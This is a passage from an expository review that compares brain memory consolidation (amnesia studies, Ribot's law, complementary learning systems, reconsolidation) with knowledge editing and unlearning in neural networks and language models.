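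The results were more encouraging in small transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. These models first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as they memorised the limited set of rules in their training data. Deleting flat directions from the MLP in the second of three blocks made the models worse on the memorised rules and better on new ones, closing about half the gap to the best performance reached during training. Deleting them from the attention layer in that block only hurt performance.

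Useful knowledge can still end up among the flat directions. To show how, Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model with $r$ useful features and $d$ random "barcode" features, which carry no general information but help the model fit wrong labels. The barcode features have a variance of 1. With $n$ training examples, a useful feature blends into them if its variance is below

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

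With 100 barcode features and $n-r=400$, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 2 would stand out, but deleting the barcodes would also partly remove one with a variance of 1.2. Deleting any directions makes this model worse when few labels are wrong, but deleting some of them helps when more are wrong. The weak useful features may be a fair analogy for rare facts and arithmetic in a language model, though the analysis covers only the linear case.

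### Aiming at one item

None of these edits lets the user choose what to delete. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish their method from unlearning for this reason, and Goodfire calls its edit heavy-handed and "not yet mature". These edits are of little use for deleting one phone number because they also delete thousands of other rare things.

Bernstein and colleagues also tried a more selective version, computing the Fisher matrix for a single picture and deleting its most curved directions. When they deleted nine directions for one mislabelled photograph, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled photographs their assigned labels, so the side effects were small. After such edits, the network also gave the targeted photographs their true labels more often than their wrong ones. Deleting nine directions for one noise image had larger side effects, lowering accuracy on the whole set of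 noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so the noise images evidently shared some of the directions that were supposed to be specific to one image.

Another approach uses curvature to limit the side effects of an ordinary edit. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 false facts from CounterFact, but allowed changes only in directions where the loss on general text is nearly flat. The edited model gave the new answer 79% of the time when the prompt set up a question-and-answer format, and 38% of the time when it didn't. Its score on grade-school maths was 76.5%, compared with 73.5% before the edit and 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a small image classifier, where they could compute the exact curvature, the K-FAC approximation gave a similar balance between new and old learning.

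Ikram and colleagues made changes in flat directions that spared arithmetic, whereas Merullo and colleagues damaged it by deleting flat directions. The results may differ because the edits differ greatly. Ikram and colleagues added a limited change and left the existing contents in place, while Merullo and colleagues removed everything below a cut-off. The curvature formula also holds only for small changes, and setting thousands of components to zero may be a very large one.

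Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, applied the same restriction to unlearning. On a benchmark about invented authors, they compared training in flat directions with training in equally many steep or random ones. Training in the flat directions suppressed the unwanted answers more and left the model's other abilities intact. Training in the steep or random directions damaged some of those abilities at the highest learning rate.

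A harder test used the text of real books. The model's score for reciting the unwanted text fell from 99.7 to 11.6, slightly below the 14.2 of a model trained without that text. But its score on knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 69.1 to 55.8, while the model trained without the unwanted text scored 68.6. Averaging may be part of the problem here too, since it can make a direction look safe to change when only one of the retained facts depends on it.

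## How brains consolidate memories: amnesia, dementia and the main theories

Sorting a network's weights by curvature separates knowledge it uses often from knowledge it uses rarely, but both kinds share the same matrices. In brains, the separation between kinds of memory is easier to see. Damage to the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, can destroy memories of the past few years while vocabulary and older knowledge survive. Damage to the outer temporal cortex, part of the brain's folded surface layer, can have nearly the opposite effect. Neuroscientists broadly agree on these effects but not on the reason for them. Old memories may have moved from the hippocampus to the cortex, or the surviving memories may differ in kind from the lost ones.

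### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison, known in research papers as "patient H.M.", had fewer seizures afterwards but could no longer form lasting memories of events. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he did not recognise the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. He had also forgotten the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier. Yet he could learn new motor skills, and tests of his reasoning and perception found no deficit. According to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*, Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported similar memory loss in eight patients in 1957.

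Brain damage can cause anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the damage. In 1881, the French psychologist Théodule Ribot proposed that brain damage harms recent memories more than old ones, a pattern now known as Ribot's law.

Some of the clearest evidence for memory consolidation comes from animals, because experimenters can choose the delay between learning and damage. In 1992, Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats electric shocks, paired with a tone, in a particular cage. Rats that lost the hippocampus a day later showed no fear of the cage, but those that lost it 28 days later were still afraid. Both groups still feared the tone.

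McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, stress that the animals with hippocampal damage did better on older memories than on recent ones. Something must therefore have strengthened the copy of each older memory in the cortex after the event. If the brain only made one copy in the hippocampus that faded fast and another in the cortex that faded slowly, losing the hippocampus would still matter less for older memories. But a damaged animal could never remember an old event better than a recent one, because its only remaining copy would have been fading since the event.

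The human evidence is less clear. *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation* (Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed studies of patients whose injuries had a definite date. It left out the years after the injury, because patients may never have formed those memories properly. In one well-known data set, H.M. scored better on older material, but his low scores were all for material from the years after his surgery. Ketonis and colleagues see no retrograde amnesia for the years before it.

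Overall, 68% of the decade-by-decade data did not fit Ribot's law as they defined it, which required patients to do better on older material and to catch up with healthy people. The gap can also narrow because healthy people forget older material. If patients score 40% for every decade while healthy people score 80% for recent decades and 60% for older ones, the gap halves, although the patients remember the older decades no better.

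Their definition is strict, however, because they counted an average change of three percentage points or less as flat. The patients' memory for personal incidents improved by exactly three points per period. The patients caught up in eight of nine tests by the older method of comparing gaps. Ribot's pattern was also more common after damage to the hippocampus or temporal lobes, where most theories predict it. The reanalysis supports the claim that other injuries cause amnesia in other ways more than it undermines Ribot's law.

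Ribot's law also lumps together different kinds of memory, which is a bigger complication. *Episodic* memory covers events a person has lived through, and *semantic* memory covers facts and the meanings of words. *Memory consolidation, retrograde amnesia and the hippocampal complex* (Nadel and Moscovitch, 1997) reviewed patients with damage in and around the hippocampus. Those with large lesions had often lost memories of personal episodes from the previous 25 to 40 years, or from their whole lives, with little or no gradient. Their memory loss for public events and famous people usually went back 10 to 30 years and more often followed the law. Word meanings survived best. One man had lost his personal memories of an entire period but could define words that had entered the language during it, such as "AIDS".

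Semantic dementia, by contrast, damages the temporal cortex outside the hippocampal system. Patients lose words and concepts but still remember events relatively well. The words they learned early and use often last longest. Nadel and Moscovitch cite a study in which these patients remembered recent events better than remote ones, the reverse of Ribot's law.

The reversal is weak evidence by itself because it has more than one possible explanation. If old memories depend on the cortex alone and recent ones still have help from the hippocampus, damage to the cortex should harm the old ones most. Nadel and Moscovitch instead explain the reversal by damage to the frontal lobes, which organise the search for distant memories and which this dementia also tends to affect.

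People whose hippocampal region was damaged around birth have poor memory for events. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) report in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* that many of them still learn enough facts to complete at least high school. Their cortex evidently acquires a great deal of general knowledge without a normal hippocampus, though the remaining tissue may still help.

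### Standard consolidation

David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus quickly records events in a simple form, which the cortex can later sort and store. *Memory, modelling and Marr* suggests that H.M. and similar patients may have influenced the idea. Larry Squire and Pablo Alvarez gave the standard theory its best-known form in 1995.

Suppose someone attends a birthday party. The sight of the cake, the sound of the singing and the names of the guests activate neurons in different parts of the cortex. The connections between these neurons are weak at first, so the cake alone cannot bring back the song. The hippocampus stores an index, a small set of neurons that can reactivate the whole pattern. Each time this happens, the cortical neurons fire together and the connections between them grow a little stronger. Eventually the cake can bring back the song without the hippocampus.

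This gradual change is *systems consolidation*. A much faster process, synaptic consolidation, stabilises the individual connections between neurons within hours. Much of systems consolidation may happen during sleep, when the hippocampus replays recent activity. *From Correlation to Causation*, a 2025 review, describes replay as a precisely timed interaction between brief ripples in the hippocampus, bursts of activity called spindles, and slow waves in the cortex.

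The theory explains Ribot's law, since old memories have had more time to become independent. Experiments with drugs that briefly switch off a brain region without destroying it also support the theory. *Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* describes rats that learned to avoid stepping down onto a floor where they had received a shock. Blocking transmission in the hippocampus with a drug impaired the memory 1, 6, 13 and 20 days after training, but not after 31. In the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex, the same drug still impaired the memory at 31 days but not at 60.

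Other laboratories have not found the gradient. Sutherland (2026), in *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, looks back on many attempts to show that rats with hippocampal damage keep old memories better than recent ones, none of which produced a reliable difference. *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity* also reports equal loss of recent and remote fear memories after complete lesions, and rules out toxin-induced seizures as the explanation.

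Differences in training may explain some of this disagreement. Kim and Fanselow paired a tone with a shock 15 times in one session, which is more shocks than Sutherland's animal care committee would allow. The tone may have mattered too. A conference report described in Nadel and Moscovitch's review suggests that rats showed a gradient when a signal preceded the shock, but lost memories of all ages equally when there was no signal. If so, both sides' findings could be correct for the training they used.

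The main objection to the standard theory in humans is that consolidation would take too long. Patients with large lesions can lose memories of episodes going back decades, so consolidation would have to take decades. Nadel and Moscovitch point out that for much of history most people would have died before it finished. The standard theory also implies that lesions should affect memories of episodes and facts alike, but often they don't.

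### Complementary learning systems and the penguin

McClelland and colleagues drew on the failures of artificial neural networks to propose why memories would start outside the cortex, even if they end up there.

In a classic experiment, people learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, they can still recall more than half of the first. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a similar task to a neural network in 1989, it lost practically all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second, an effect they named *catastrophic interference*.

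McClelland and colleagues used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn about plants and animals. Given "robin" and "can", the network had to output "grow", "move" and "fly". The researchers presented every fact many times, mixed with all the others, and the network's weights changed slightly each time. After 200 passes through the facts, its eight internal units represented plants and animals differently. After 500, they also distinguished trees from flowers and birds from fish. This structure let the network generalise. When the researchers added the sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, it also gave the right answers about what sparrows have and can do.

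They then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. In *focused* learning, they trained it repeatedly on only the penguin facts. It learned them quickly, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish can do everything a penguin can, but its answers about other birds got much worse. In *interleaved* learning, they mixed the penguin facts in with all the old ones. The network took far longer to learn the new facts, but its old knowledge hardly suffered.

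A smaller example shows where the interference comes from. Give each bird three features: being a bird, being a robin and being a penguin. The robin is (1, 1, 0) and the penguin is (1, 0, 1). The answer to "can it fly?" is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network starts with weights of (1, 0, 0), so every bird flies. Training on the penguin alone changes only the weights for "bird" and "penguin", by equal amounts, until the penguin's answer is 0:

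$$(1,0,0)\;\rightarrow\;(0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$$

The robin's answer has now dropped to 0.5. If training alternates between the two birds in small steps, the weights settle at

$$\left(\tfrac23,\;\tfrac13,\;-\tfrac23\right)$$

which gives exactly 1 for the robin and 0 for the penguin. The robin examples push back whenever the penguin examples weaken the shared weight, until the network puts the exception in the weights for the individual birds. The interference comes from the shared feature, just as Pike Place Market moved to Paris with the Space Needle because their keys overlapped.

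If the two birds shared no features, focused learning would do no harm. But then the network could not use what it learned about robins to make predictions about sparrows. McClelland and colleagues argue that the brain therefore needs two systems. The hippocampus can store each experience at once, in its own sparse pattern that overlaps little with others. The cortex uses overlapping patterns and learns slowly. The hippocampus replays new experiences among older ones, which gives the cortex interleaved training.

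Slow learning has a second advantage, which applies even without old knowledge to protect. McClelland and colleagues illustrate it with a simple rule for the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$,

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\epsilon\,(a_i a_j-w_{ij})$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activities and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. If $\epsilon$ is 1, every experience overwrites the last. With smaller values, the weight becomes a running average over many experiences. For independent experiences, its typical error is $\sqrt{\epsilon/(2-\epsilon)}$ times their normal variation, or 23% for a rate of 0.1 and 7% for 0.01. The more accurate estimate takes about ten times as many experiences to build up.

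Later simulations support the value of interleaving. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, training a network on a second task cut its accuracy on the first to 52%, no better than chance. Mixing the two tasks prevented this, and so did periods of simulated sleep during the new training. As suggestive evidence from medicine, McClelland and colleagues cite work by Michael Merzenich in which prolonged practice of one movement blurred the cortex's map of the limb and caused a loss of coordination. Varied, interleaved exercises could reverse this loss.

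The cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Moscovitch and Gilboa describe studies in which people learned new words with little involvement of the hippocampus when the words fitted what they already knew. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory to allow the cortex to learn information quickly when it is consistent with existing knowledge. This agrees with the penguin example, because a fact that fits the shared weights needs only small changes to them. In the updated theory, the hippocampus can also generalise to some extent, and replay can favour experiences that matter to the animal's goals. Kumaran told R&D World that the original theory had inspired the replay buffers of game-playing AI.

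### Multiple traces and their transformation

Complementary learning systems theory explains why consolidation might be slow, but like the standard theory, it doesn't easily explain why some patients lose memories of events from their whole lives. Nadel and Moscovitch proposed *multiple trace theory* (not the older theory of recognition memory with the same name) to account for these patients. They agree that the hippocampus stores an index to patterns in the cortex, but they think the memory of an episode depends on that index for as long as the memory lasts.

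Whenever someone recalls an episode, the hippocampus records the recollection as a new experience, with a trace of its own. Old memories that have survived therefore tend to have many traces. Suppose damage destroys each trace independently with probability $d$. A memory with $k$ traces keeps at least one of them with probability

$$1-d^{\,k}$$

If $d$ is 0.5, a recent memory with one trace has a 50% chance of surviving, and an old one with four traces has a 94% chance. If $d$ is 0.9, the chances are 10% and 34%. If the damage is complete, neither survives. So partial damage produces the pattern described by Ribot's law without any transfer to the cortex, and only complete damage can distinguish this theory from the standard one.

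Facts are stored differently. Someone may learn on a school trip that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and then come across the fact in many other settings. The resulting traces share the fact but not the setting, so the cortex can extract the fact and store it separately. This account fits well with the patient who could define "AIDS" but had lost his memory of the years in which he learned the word. It also fits semantic dementia, which damages the areas that hold the extracted knowledge.

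Opponents reply that some patients with hippocampal damage describe remote episodes in normal detail. Moscovitch and Gilboa acknowledge studies with this finding but call them a minority, and suspect that their measures of detail were not sensitive enough. In some of the cases that Nadel and Moscovitch relied on, the damage extended beyond the hippocampal region, so the cortex may have lost part of the memory. Brain scans avoid that problem, and many show the hippocampus active when people recall detailed events of any age. But this activity could also come from storing the new experience of remembering, which must happen according to multiple trace theory.

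The division between episodes and facts is too simple. Moscovitch and Gilboa report that patients with hippocampal damage also lose some richness of vocabulary and some details about geography and famous people. *Trace transformation theory*, the successor to multiple trace theory, therefore puts more weight on how detailed a memory is than on whether it is an episode or a fact. A detailed memory of a birthday party includes particulars such as who came and what they wore. The gist might be only that Sam brought out the cake. A schema is more general still and covers what happens at birthday parties. The rear part of the hippocampus supports the details, the front part supports the gist, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports schemas. All these versions can exist from the start, and time and the situation determine which one a person or animal uses.

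Animals seem to generalise as memories age. Tompary (2017) describes an experiment in which rodents learned a series of platform locations in a pool. A day later, they tended to swim to particular places where a platform had been. After 30 days, they searched according to the overall distribution of the locations.

Gordon Winocur and colleagues found that the change can be reversed. Their rats had an old fear memory that no longer depended on the hippocampus and that applied to cages in general. Returning the rats to the original training cage made the fear specific to that cage and dependent on the hippocampus again. This is hard to explain if consolidation only moves memories in one direction.

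The theory risks being circular, because a supporter can call any old memory that survives the loss of the hippocampus gist or schema. It is only testable if researchers measure a memory's detail without knowing the state of the hippocampus. That is feasible with rats and test cages, but much harder with a description of somebody's wedding, because nobody has a record to check it against.

### Forgetting without consolidation

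Yonelinas, Ranganath and colleagues (2019), in *A contextual binding theory of episodic memory*, go further and reject the idea that episodes are transferred to the cortex. In their view, the hippocampus ties the content of an event to its context, including the place, the time and the person's state of mind. Context drifts gradually, and memories with similar contexts interfere with each other. For example, a commuter who parks in the same garage every day forgets where the car was last Tuesday because of interference from the many similar memories of parking there.

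Contextual drift also offers another explanation for replay. Soon after an event, the context has hardly changed, so it keeps activating the neurons that were active during it. Replay could therefore just be lingering activity from encoding, rather than the hippocampus training the cortex. *A contextual binding theory of episodic memory* attributes the benefit of sleep to a lack of new, interfering experiences.

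Contextual binding predicts that losing the entire hippocampus erases memories of old and recent episodes equally, so Ribot's law needs another explanation. *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* describes an idea of Laird Cermak's that could explain it. People retell old events until the memories become more like facts, and facts resist amnesia better than episodes do.

Antony and Schapiro (2019) reply that the evidence already suggests an active and critical role for replay in consolidation, although they would like to see experiments that directly manipulate the hippocampus's influence on the cortex. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (Park and Kaang, 2026) reviews several such experiments. Disrupting the coordination of ripples and spindles during sleep harms later fear memory, which is hard to explain if sleep helps memory only by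 keeping new experiences out. But the disruption harms recent memories as well as remote ones, so it may damage the hippocampal memory itself rather than its transfer to the cortex.

Another result is more favourable to consolidation. When researchers artificially activated the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, a memory took on features of an old one, including less dependence on the hippocampus. But switching off CA1, a part of the hippocampus, impaired memories more than six months old, which is a large part of a mouse's life. Park and Kaang conclude that the hippocampus stays involved in remote memories while the cortex takes on a growing role. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a review from October 2026, also says that the field has moved beyond the idea of a simple transfer. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human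 Memory*, from May 2026, still presents the standard theory and multiple trace theory as rivals.

### Consolidating only what helps to generalise

None of these theories gives a quantitative rule for which memories should reach the cortex. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) derives one by assuming that the cortex should store whatever improves its predictions.

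Their model has three parts. A *teacher* represents the environment and produces experiences, each with inputs and a noisy outcome. A *notebook*, representing the hippocampus, stores each experience after a single exposure. A *student*, representing the cortex, learns by gradient descent while the notebook replays the stored experiences. In the main simulations, the student had 100 weights and the notebook held 100 experiences. Sun and colleagues varied the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise.

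With no noise, more replay always made the student better at predicting new outcomes. With a ratio of 4, replay helped up to a point, then the student began to learn the noise and its predictions got worse. With a ratio of 0.05, nearly any replay was harmful. The student could eventually reproduce the old experiences in every case, but a brain that transferred everything to the cortex would make poor predictions.

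The trade-off is easy to calculate for a single weight. Let the true value have variance $R$ and the noise variance 1, so that $R$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The notebook holds one noisy observation, and the student moves a share $s$ of the way from zero to that observation. Its average squared error about the true value is

$$(1-s)^2R+s^2$$

which is smallest when $s=R/(1+R)$. For $R=4$, the student should go 80% of the way, which gives an error of 0.8, compared with 1 if it copies the observation fully. For $R=0.05$, it should go only about 5% of the way. Copying fully would again give an error of 1, while learning nothing would give 0.05.

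The theory can therefore produce different kinds of amnesia from one mechanism. Predictable relationships consolidate in the student, so losing the notebook causes a graded loss in which older memories survive better than recent ones. Memories of unpredictable relationships stay in the notebook and are lost with it, however old they are. If the student had already learned a relationship well before the new experience, losing the notebook may not impair memory of that relationship.

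Predictability here is a property of individual relationships within an event, not of the whole event. A child who spends a day at a lake might consolidate what ducks look like but not which duck came first. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary, but it is consistently true, so it would presumably count as predictable.

However, Sun and colleagues cannot yet measure the predictability of a real experience, or of the tasks in past experiments, so someone could explain a flat gradient after the fact by calling the task unpredictable. They acknowledge that the theory fits existing results only under plausible assumptions that may be wrong. The brain would also need a way to stop consolidation at the right time. In the simulations, it worked fairly well to set aside about a tenth of the experiences as a test and stop replay when the student's errors on that tenth began to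 rise. Nobody has found a mechanism that would do this in a brain. The obvious next step would be to run experiments that deliberately vary predictability.

### Erasing a memory, or only hiding it

All these theories rely on what people and animals can no longer do to infer where memories are. But an amnesic patient may have lost the memory or only the ability to retrieve it. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early discussion of retrograde amnesia in which it was impossible to choose between these explanations. The paper's own experiments show that a memory can survive when retrieval fails. Rats with partial hippocampal damage seemed to have forgotten the location of a platform in a pool. After a reminder session with the platform in the wrong place, they searched in its original location. The reminder could not have taught them that location, so the memory must have survived.

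Three experiments on fear memories have shaped the debate over erasure. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone. A day later they played the tone again and then injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into the amygdala, a region near the hippocampus that is central to fear. In the next test, the rats froze much less at the tone. Without the reminder, the drug had no such effect. The procedure also worked when the reminder and injection came two weeks after training, long after synaptic consolidation should have finished.

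Nader and colleagues concluded that recalling a memory makes it unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process known as *reconsolidation*. Park and Kaang describe a similar effect in the hippocampus, where the drug anisomycin, given after a reminder, disrupted fear memories more than four weeks old. On this view, even a consolidated memory can still change, and the way to change one memory without affecting the others is to reactivate it first.

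In 2009, Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues raised the level of a protein called CREB in a small share of the neurons in the amygdalas of mice, which makes those neurons more likely to become part of a new memory. After the mice had learned to fear a tone, the researchers killed only these neurons with a toxin. The mice lost the fear, and it did not come back. Killing a similar number of random neurons had no such effect. The mice that lost the fear could still learn a new one, so their amygdalas still worked.

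This is the closest thing in the animal literature to deleting a single memory. The method depended on marking the neurons before the mice learned anything, so it cannot find a memory that already exists. It removed the neurons that linked the tone to fear, but the mice may still have recognized the tone, which a test of freezing would not detect.

In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that drugs erase memories. They labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a cage, so that light could later switch them on. An injection of anisomycin straight after training caused amnesia, and the mice did not freeze when returned to the cage. But they froze in a different, harmless cage when the researchers shone light on the labelled neurons. The memory was "silent", meaning that direct stimulation could retrieve it but natural cues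 could not.

The drug had prevented the usual strengthening of the connections onto these neurons, yet the pattern of connections between them had survived. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern stores the information and that the stronger connections make it accessible. Freezing is a crude measure of memory, so the mice may have recovered the fear without the details of the cage. Still, the result means that amnesia after anisomycin cannot by itself demonstrate erasure, including in reconsolidation experiments. *Retrograde Amnesia*, a review of the animal research, had already described failed retrieval as an alternative explanation for amnesia. Amnesia after the neurons are killed is harder to attribute to failed retrieval, because those neurons can no longer be stimulated.

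Newer work shows that the effect of a deletion also depends on when and where it happens. According to Park and Kaang, destroying the neurons that hold a memory in either CA1 or the retrosplenial cortex prevents a lasting memory from forming and stops the corresponding neurons in the prefrontal cortex from maturing. An early deletion in one region can therefore prevent copies elsewhere, but once those copies have matured, deleting the original may no longer be enough to remove the memory.

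### What damage should spare

The theories predict different effects from brain damage, but most published arguments concern loss of the hippocampus. The table's predictions for damage to the temporal cortex are partly inferred from each theory's mechanism.

| Theory | What survives complete loss of the hippocampus | What survives damage to the temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Standard consolidation | Old episodes and old facts alike, with their details | Recent memories, better than old ones |
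| Complementary learning systems | Whatever replay has already built into the cortex, and slowly learned skills | Recent, specific experiences, better than general knowledge |
| Multiple trace theory | Facts and word meanings, but no true episodes of any age | Episodes, better than words and concepts |
| Trace transformation | Schemas and general knowledge, without the details of particular events | Perceptual details of events, with less of their meaning |
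| Contextual binding | Knowledge that does not depend on a remembered context | Episodes, as far as their content does not rely on the lost concepts |
| Consolidation for generalisation | Predictable relationships that have had time to consolidate | Unpredictable details still in the hippocampus |

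## What remains after a fact is edited or unlearned

Theories of memory consolidation predict which memories survive when part of the brain is lost, and similar reasoning can be applied to networks. If knowledge moves as it ages, the right layers to edit depend on when the model learned an item. If repeated items end up in overlapping storage, removing one should damage others stored with it, while removing a rare item should do less damage. If detail and gist are stored as separate traces, deleting the exact wording of a passage should leave its gist. But these predictions assume that one part of a network corresponds to the hippocampus and another to the cortex, which is doubtful.

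### Looking for a hippocampus in a transformer

Even if the depth hypothesis is right, late layers are unlike the hippocampus, and early layers unlike the cortex, in most of the ways that matter. The cortex can still recall facts and word meanings after the hippocampus is gone, whereas a transformer's layers are stages of one computation. The same gradient trains them all at every step. No layer clearly works as a fast store, and models memorise little of a passage seen only once in training. Ordinary training also does not copy what a late layer has learned into an early one. The gradient passes backwards through the late layers, so they influence what the early ones learn, but it carries the errors on the current text and does not replay old memories.

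A language model's closest equivalent to a fast store is its context window, the text available to it while it answers. The model can use a name from its prompt immediately, but it loses the name when the text is gone. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (2026) treats consolidation as the gradual loss of details that don't help to predict the future. In language models, it applies this idea to the cache, which holds a model's activations for the text it has already processed.

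*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a person as a set of stored memories plus a network that works like a language model. The network takes memories as input when they are recalled, and training gradually absorbs the frequently recalled ones into its weights. A "virtual lesion" deletes one memory from the set. This stops the memory from affecting behaviour only if the network has not yet absorbed it. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the effects of hippocampal damage.

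The argument is sound but close to true by definition, because deleting a file cannot change a network's weights. It applies to a chatbot that keeps notes about its users. Deleting a note works until someone fine-tunes the model on conversations that used the note. But the fast store in this case is outside the network, so the argument is not a reason to prefer one layer over another.

Simulations that reproduce the effect of time also tend to have two memory stores built in. The network in *Neural-network simulations of memory consolidation and reconsolidation* (2019) has a simulated hippocampus and a cortical region. Switching off the hippocampus impaired recall 3 days after training but not after 30, and switching off the cortical region did the opposite. A transformer has no such division, so it may not show the same pattern.

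### Whether facts move between layers

Facts could still shift between layers for some other reason. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies. At successive points they looked for the model's *circuit*, a small set of connections that achieves over 70% of the whole model's performance on those facts. The circuits changed quickly at first and then settled, after seven epochs in the smallest GPT-2 and after one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. In GPT-2's early phase, attention heads that carry an attribute to the final token appeared in the middle and deep layers. Later the structure barely changed but performance kept improving. The researchers think this happened because the lower layers were building richer representations of each person, and they call the overall pattern deep-to-shallow.

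I don't think that is a transfer from late layers to early ones, though it sounds like one. The deep layers first develop a way to extract an attribute for anybody, which is closer to a general skill. Nothing in the experiment shows one person's birthday in layer 10 first and layer 3 later. The models also had at most 1.3 billion weights. A proper test would damage the same layers at different delays after learning, as Kim and Fanselow did with rats.

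Recently learned knowledge does seem easier to remove than older knowledge. Most *unlearning* methods train a model further to worsen its performance on a "forget set" while preserving it on a "retain set". Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, applied one such method to two models that handle images and text. They used it on real faces and landmarks from pretraining and on invented ones they had added by fine-tuning. With identical settings, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

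This resembles Ribot's law, the pattern in which recent memories are the most vulnerable, even though the network has no second store. But the real landmarks had probably appeared far more often and in more varied contexts. That extra exposure could explain the difference without any knowledge having moved between stores.

### Frequent facts, rare facts and their neighbours

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million weights from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing the models a sixth of the people ten times as often as the rest. They then unlearned the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, the score on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to continue a biography instead of answering a question, it kept about 20 points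 more of its score for the people it had seen more often.

The same happened with real facts in OLMo-7B, where the common facts had appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. In some cases the model stopped giving a common answer but still recognised it in a true-or-false test, scoring at least 99% throughout. So common facts are harder to unlearn, as the theory of a shared store predicts. It could also simply be that more training on a fact strengthens the association, wherever it is stored.

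The damage to other knowledge fits the theory less well. Unlearning reduced the small model's scores on questions about other people by 25%, but its ability to complete their biographies by only 10%, so much of the harm was to question answering in general rather than to neighbouring facts. Larger models lost the targeted answers while keeping even more of the biographies.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give better evidence about neighbours in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. Removal was much harder when the training text combined facts to remove and facts to keep about the same person in one passage than when each fact had its own sentence.

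Chew and colleagues argue that some harm is unavoidable for pretrained knowledge. If the score on the target must fall by $\gamma$, they prove under certain assumptions that the score on other knowledge falls by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

A bound of this form follows from two assumptions. The first is that the target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in weight space, so changing it by $\gamma$ requires moving the weights at least $\gamma/K$. The second is that the score on other knowledge falls in every direction from the original weights, with curvature $\mu$, apart from a small leftover slope $\varepsilon_0$. For $\gamma=0.6$, $K=2$, $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$, the weights must move at least 0.3, and the score on other knowledge drops by at least 0.03. For fine-tuned knowledge the minimum drop is zero, because one can restore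 the weights from before fine-tuning.

The weak part of the argument is the phrase "in every direction". Merullo and colleagues found many directions in which the average loss is nearly flat, so moving along them could do almost no harm. Their edit also destroyed rare facts first, which supports the idea that rare items are easier to remove, even if not one at a time.

Image classifiers seem to contradict this. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared versions of ResNet-18 that had unlearned certain pictures with versions retrained without them. The two disagreed on roughly 7 to 15% of predictions when the pictures were highly memorised, and on 3 to 5% when they were not. But a picture of a typical cat is easy to "unlearn" because a network that never saw it would still call it a cat, so there is almost nothing to remove. Facts, by contrast, have to be memorised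 whether they are rare or common, and frequency affects how firmly.

### Wording and content

Wu and colleagues measured memory for wording and for content separately. After training on one sentence per fact, Llama 2 7B gave the right ending an average probability of 0.95 in that sentence and 0.47 in a new paraphrase. After training on three paraphrases of each fact, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. Memory for wording and memory for content can therefore change independently to some extent. But the facts whose content was remembered more strongly were easier to unlearn, by both measures. If content were stored separately from wording, one would expect strengthening it to make it harder to remove.

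The biographies from Krishnan and colleagues go against the prediction more directly, because unlearning removed the answers but left much of the text. What survives seems to depend on how the unlearning presented the fact, not on a fixed division between detail and gist. Forgetting can also extend beyond the wording used in unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning in one language carried over to others, with little comparable damage to the facts the model was meant to keep.

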